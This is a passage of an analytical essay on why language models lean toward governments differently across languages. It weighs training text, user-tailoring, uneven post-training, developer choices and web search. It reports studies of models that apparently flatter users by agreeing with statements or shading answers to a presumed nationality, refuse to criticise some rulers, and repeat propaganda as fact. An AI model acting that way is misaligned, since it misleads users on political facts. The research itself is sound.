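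The shift may not be very robust, however. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Their four main experiments had 30 to 60 items each, compared with four to 12 per task in the original study. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four, although GPT's answers differed by language in two and ERNIE's in one. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, which means this was not an exact replication. They also made the models justify every answer and, in one experiment, told them in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. If language matters mainly because it suggests whom the model should speak for, that instruction would remove much of the effect.

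An effect that appears in some models and tasks but not others is a poor explanation for a political difference that appeared in all four models Waight and colleagues tested. But this evidence is only indirect, because speakers of different languages could reason the same way and still disagree about whether the courts in Beijing are fair.

Waight and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they gave Llama 2 further training. Government-scripted news made the model more favorable to China than other Chinese news on similar topics from the same years did. National feeling is unlikely to explain the difference, since both sets of articles came from Chinese newspapers. However, the other articles were also state-controlled, so the experiment shows what scripting adds to ordinary state control, but not what Chinese journalists would write without any control.

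A third set of documents, random Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated ones removed, also made the model somewhat more favorable to the government. That could be due to sincere opinion, state text that the researchers failed to identify, or censors' deletion of critical pages.

A sharper test would compare subjects, because state-coordinated text is much more common on some than on others. Waight and colleagues found that 3% to 24% of the Chinese documents in a public corpus that mentioned particular leaders and institutions overlapped with such text, compared with 1.64% of all Chinese documents. If this text causes the gap between Chinese and English answers, the gap should be largest for the subjects with the most overlap. If sincere opinion causes it, the gap should instead follow what people in China think of each leader or institution. Surveys could measure those opinions, although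 people who fear the authorities may not answer candidly.

### Guessing who is asking

Someone who writes in Turkish probably has a connection to Türkiye, and a model might be more tactful about the country for that reason. In that case, telling the model that the user is Turkish should have the same effect as writing in Turkish. Let F(language, user) stand for how favorably a model describes Türkiye. Researchers could then measure two effects separately:

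effect of nationality = F(English, Turkish user) − F(English, Australian user)

effect of language = F(Turkish, Turkish user) − F(English, Turkish user).

If the model only adjusts its answers to avoid offending the user, the first effect should be large and the second close to zero. The second should remain large if Turkish prompts draw on different training text, even though the model is given the user's nationality in both cases.

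No published study appears to have done this for the 37 countries, but there is good evidence that nationality matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about territorial disputes, the gap between languages grew by about half if they made it begin its answer with "As a citizen of" and the name of a claimant country. Sun and Wang also point out that telling the model to act as a Chinese person was enough to change the cultural tendencies Lu and colleagues had measured.

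*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring the second effect. The researchers gave five models the gender, age, education and income of each of 2,000 participants from an online survey of political attitudes in China. They told the models to imagine being that person and predict their answers to questions about capitalism, individualism, foreign aid and two other subjects. Switching to Chinese prompts improved accuracy for most models on capitalism and for two models on individualism, but did not improve it consistently across subjects.

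Language seems to add little once the prompt specifies who is speaking, which supports the tailoring explanation. But accuracy is a poor substitute for favorability, because answers can become more favorable to a government without becoming more or less accurate. Some of the simulations were also crude. On the capitalism question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave almost every low-income person the same answer, regardless of the rest of the description. If most of the prompt had so little effect, its language may have had little effect too. DeepSeek-R1 gave invalid answers 57% of the time on average, so the main comparison excludes it.

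A cruder way to please users is to agree with whatever they say. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, designed a test that cancels this out. They gave 11 models one statement on each of seven subjects in US–China relations, along with a reversed version. One statement was that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed version swapped "preserve" and "undermine". They scored each answer from −2 (most favorable to China) to +2 (most favorable to the United States) and averaged the two versions:

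lean = (score on the original + score on the reversed version)/2.

A model that agrees with both versions scores +1 on one and −1 on the other, so its lean is zero. Mistral's model tended to agree with statements more than any other model, but its lean was only 0.05. Qwen's answers depended on the wording just as much, and its lean was −0.73.

All 11 models leaned more toward China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.06). Switching from English to Portuguese moved them toward China by only 0.12 points. The shift in Mandarin therefore isn't just a greater tendency to say yes in that language, and most of it doesn't come from using a language other than English.

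Neither check rules out that models tailor their answers to the user's likely nationality. A model trained to please users would take China's side in both versions of a statement if it inferred that the user was Chinese, while a user's writing in Portuguese is little evidence of which side they favor. The confidence interval also covers only variation between models. Each subject has only one statement, so a single mistranslation could affect the result for every model.

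The two effects in the Turkish example may also be hard to separate completely. A model that learned from Turkish newspapers how Turks talk about their government might use that knowledge for any user who claims to be Turkish, even in English. State media would then also be partly responsible for the effect of nationality. The content of the answers may help distinguish the two effects. Tact could explain praise, but not the exact wording of an official slogan, which the model must have learned from somewhere.

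### Uneven post-training

Developers probably train and test political caution more thoroughly in English than in Turkmen. This could widen a gap that came from the training text, or create one that didn't. Suppose a pretrained model has a favorable tilt of 0.4 in the national language and 0.1 in English, and post-training removes the tilt only in English. The gap rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the tilt in the national language still comes from the training text. Now suppose the pretrained model has no tilt in either language, and post-training makes only its English answers more critical, by 0.4. The gap is again 0.4, but none of it comes from state media.

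The second case could even produce the relationship with press freedom, if developers trained models to criticize authoritarian governments and this mainly affected their answers in English. The gap should then depend heavily on using English as the reference language, but the pattern mostly held when Waight and colleagues used Spanish or Chinese instead.

Asking about every country in every language would be a stronger test. If state media are the cause, answers about Turkmenistan should be unusually favorable in Turkmen. If weak post-training is the cause, they should also be favorable in Icelandic and Maltese, assuming models get little post-training in those languages.

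Researchers could also compare a model before and after post-training. In the study of territorial disputes, BLOOM already had a gap between languages before post-training, which nearly halved it. This is useful evidence, but BLOOM is an old model and its post-training was much simpler than what companies do today.

Outsiders can't run this test on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't release the pretrained versions. When *Nature* reviewed the paper by Waight and colleagues, a referee thought it unsurprising that models trained on Chinese media would answer differently in Chinese. Waight and colleagues replied that the result was not obvious, because languages share most of a model's weights and post-training changes those weights for all of them. They cited research in which training a model to avoid toxic language in one language carried over to others. They also suspect that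 companies generally train models toward values that don't support authoritarian governments, so post-training should have worked against their result.

This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. Many developers of open models publish both the pretrained and the finished version, so researchers could ask both the same political questions. Pretrained models often don't answer questions properly, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they give to opposing statements, as Ko did for Taiwan.

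Refusals are the most visible sign of post-training, and they seem to depend on whom the user wants to criticize. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study by the Meta Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board asked ten commercial models for seven kinds of text, such as a critical pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticize authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including Cambodia, China and Thailand. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand.

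The board made all its requests in English, as a user in Australia. So a user's risk of arrest in Bangkok can't explain the models' responses, and no Thai prompt gave Thai text an advantage. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have learned a bias from their training data or that companies might have weighed legal and other risks.

Such caution in English could shrink the gap between languages if it makes the English answers less critical of restrictive governments, or widen it if the model refuses only in English. Refusals are a less serious problem in newer models, where Waight and colleagues found the same pattern without them. Refusals may also be rarer in their study than in the board's, because asking whether a country's courts are fair is less provocative than asking for a pamphlet.

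### Developers' choices

Some political slants come from decisions by the company that makes the model. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change that steered its chatbot Grok toward a particular political topic. If such decisions caused the differences between languages, models from different companies should answer differently in the same language, and the gap between languages should vary by company.

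The first of these is clearly true. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on the same questions, and the AI judge found DeepSeek's answer more favorable to China for 99% of them, in both Chinese and English. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that the moral assessments in models' answers differ between models from different parts of the world. It also found a division among Chinese models between those that focus on an international audience and those that focus on a domestic one. Chinese developers work under the same government and can draw on much of the same Chinese text, so this division suggests that companies make real choices.

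The same study, as reported in PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, found that asking the same model in Chinese often produced a different ideological leaning than asking it in English. A company's general outlook can't explain this, since it should affect both languages. For the company to be the cause, it would have to treat the two languages differently, intentionally or not.

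Guey and colleagues measured the effects of language and of the developer's country on the same scale. Five of their 11 models came from Chinese companies, five from American companies and one from the French company Mistral. The Chinese models had an average lean of −0.75 and the American ones 0.12, a difference of 0.87 points, which is almost the same as the average shift of 0.84 between English and Mandarin. The two effects were mostly additive, so an American model in Mandarin could have about the same lean as a Chinese model in English.

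Every model shifted toward China in Mandarin, including the American ones, and the smallest shift was 0.49. Competing companies in two rival countries seem unlikely to have all decided to favor China in Mandarin. Shared training text is a simpler explanation, although that text doesn't have to come from the state.

The difference between Chinese and American models varied greatly by subject. In this table, negative numbers favor China and positive numbers favor the United States:

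| Subject | American models | Chinese models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure program | 0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | 0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs | 0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
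| Taiwan | 0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

The models differed least on economic questions and most on China's territory and its treatment of the Uyghurs, which are among the most sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. We would expect this pattern if Chinese companies trained their models to follow official positions. But these companies may also use more Chinese text in pretraining, and that text may be most one-sided on the same subjects. Guey and colleagues tested only one model per company, apart from two from OpenAI, so they can't separate the effects of a company's political decisions from those of its data, model size or training methods.

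A company's caution can hide a slant in its model's answers. ByteDance's model, for example, gave neutral answers or declined to take a side in 80% of its responses about Belt and Road, but in only 27% of those about trade. Guey and colleagues scored such responses as zero. Excluding these responses moved the model's average further toward China, to −1.70.

Another comparison suggests that the developer matters more in some languages than in others. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The questions were based on Chinese-language news, with names, dates and places removed, so a story about layoffs at a particular factory might become a question about the social effects of layoffs. GPT-4o checked the answers for Chinese state propaganda. DeepSeek's answers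 contained more of it overall. The share was highest in Simplified Chinese, lower in Traditional Chinese and close to zero in English.

Different questions probably explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Waight and colleagues, in which DeepSeek was also more favorable to China in English. Waight and colleagues asked directly about China's leaders and institutions, while Huang and colleagues asked about general subjects that rarely call for a view of China. In Chinese, DeepSeek seems to bring official language into answers about other subjects, even culture and lifestyle. That could equally reflect the company's post-training in Chinese or habits of phrasing in its Chinese training text.

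The measurement was also quite sensitive, since GPT-4o counted an answer as propaganda if it scored at least 1 out of 3 on any of five criteria, one of which was formulaic language. In a pilot test, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time. If it rates ordinary Chinese prose as more formulaic than English prose, some of the gap between languages would come from the scoring. That bias would affect both models, so the difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI in Chinese is more reliable than the difference between DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers.

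### Repeating pages from a web search

A chatbot with web search can repeat state media that wasn't in its training data if it retrieves those pages when answering. A Turkish question may lead it to Turkish news sites, and an English question to foreign ones. Search can't explain the original results for the 37 countries, because the four models answered without web access. Search matters more for newer chatbots, many of which use it by default.

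Two recent studies of Russian propaganda seem to disagree about how often this happens. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, found that two chatbots repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that the answers of five leading models agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time. The studies asked different questions and counted different things:

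| | GDI | Greene and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Claims on Kremlin-aligned sites with little or no mainstream coverage | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Five leading models |
| Answers | 128 per model on contested or false claims | Nearly 90,000, to 6,000 questions |
| Main measure | The answer repeats the claim, even if it also disputes it | The answer agrees with the narrative |
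| Result | 70% and 71% | Less than 10% |

GDI looked for data voids, subjects on which a search finds almost nothing except propaganda. For example, it asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, Russia had not, so mainstream media had nothing to report. In one answer, Mistral said Russia had taken the village. Claude also repeated the Russian Defense Ministry's claim, but added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

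Both kinds of answer count toward the 70%, although only Mistral's would mislead most readers. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. That is about 20% of all of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. These figures are closer to what Greene and Shapiro measured, but still well above 10%.

The choice of questions can account for the rest. Greene and Shapiro generated many of their questions from Kremlin narratives, but reliable media have covered and rebutted many of those narratives, so a search is likely to find the rebuttals. Suppose that one question in 20 falls into a data void. If a model accepts the false claim in 20% of its answers to those questions and in 5% of the others, its overall rate is

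0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%.

The same model would look alarming in GDI's test and fairly reliable in Greene and Shapiro's.

Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem because they tested too few questions and models. That is a fair objection to using GDI's 70% as an average for all questions about Russia, but it doesn't refute the finding that chatbots are much less reliable on subjects nobody else has written about. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard with results closer to Greene and Shapiro's view. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

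GDI also tried to stop Claude from reading propaganda by excluding 191 sites from its searches. This reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference). Perhaps other sites had copied the claims, or perhaps mentioning an event in a question makes a model more likely to assume that it happened. Either way, a chatbot having read a state-aligned page doesn't prove that the page determined its answer.

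Data voids may be more common in languages with little independent journalism. A search in Turkmen about a court in Turkmenistan might find only official pages, while an English search finds a report from a human rights group. Search would then produce the same relationship with press freedom that Waight and colleagues attribute to training data. Search could also reduce the differences between languages if the chatbot translates the question and searches in English.

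Researchers can measure this by asking every question with search turned on and again with it turned off:

contribution of search = gap with search − gap without search.

They should also record which pages the chatbot opened and in which languages. Even then, a larger gap with search might not come from propaganda. In a separate audit of information about voting in the 2026 US election, Greene and Shapiro found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Foreign propaganda is unlikely to explain mistakes about when and where Americans can vote.
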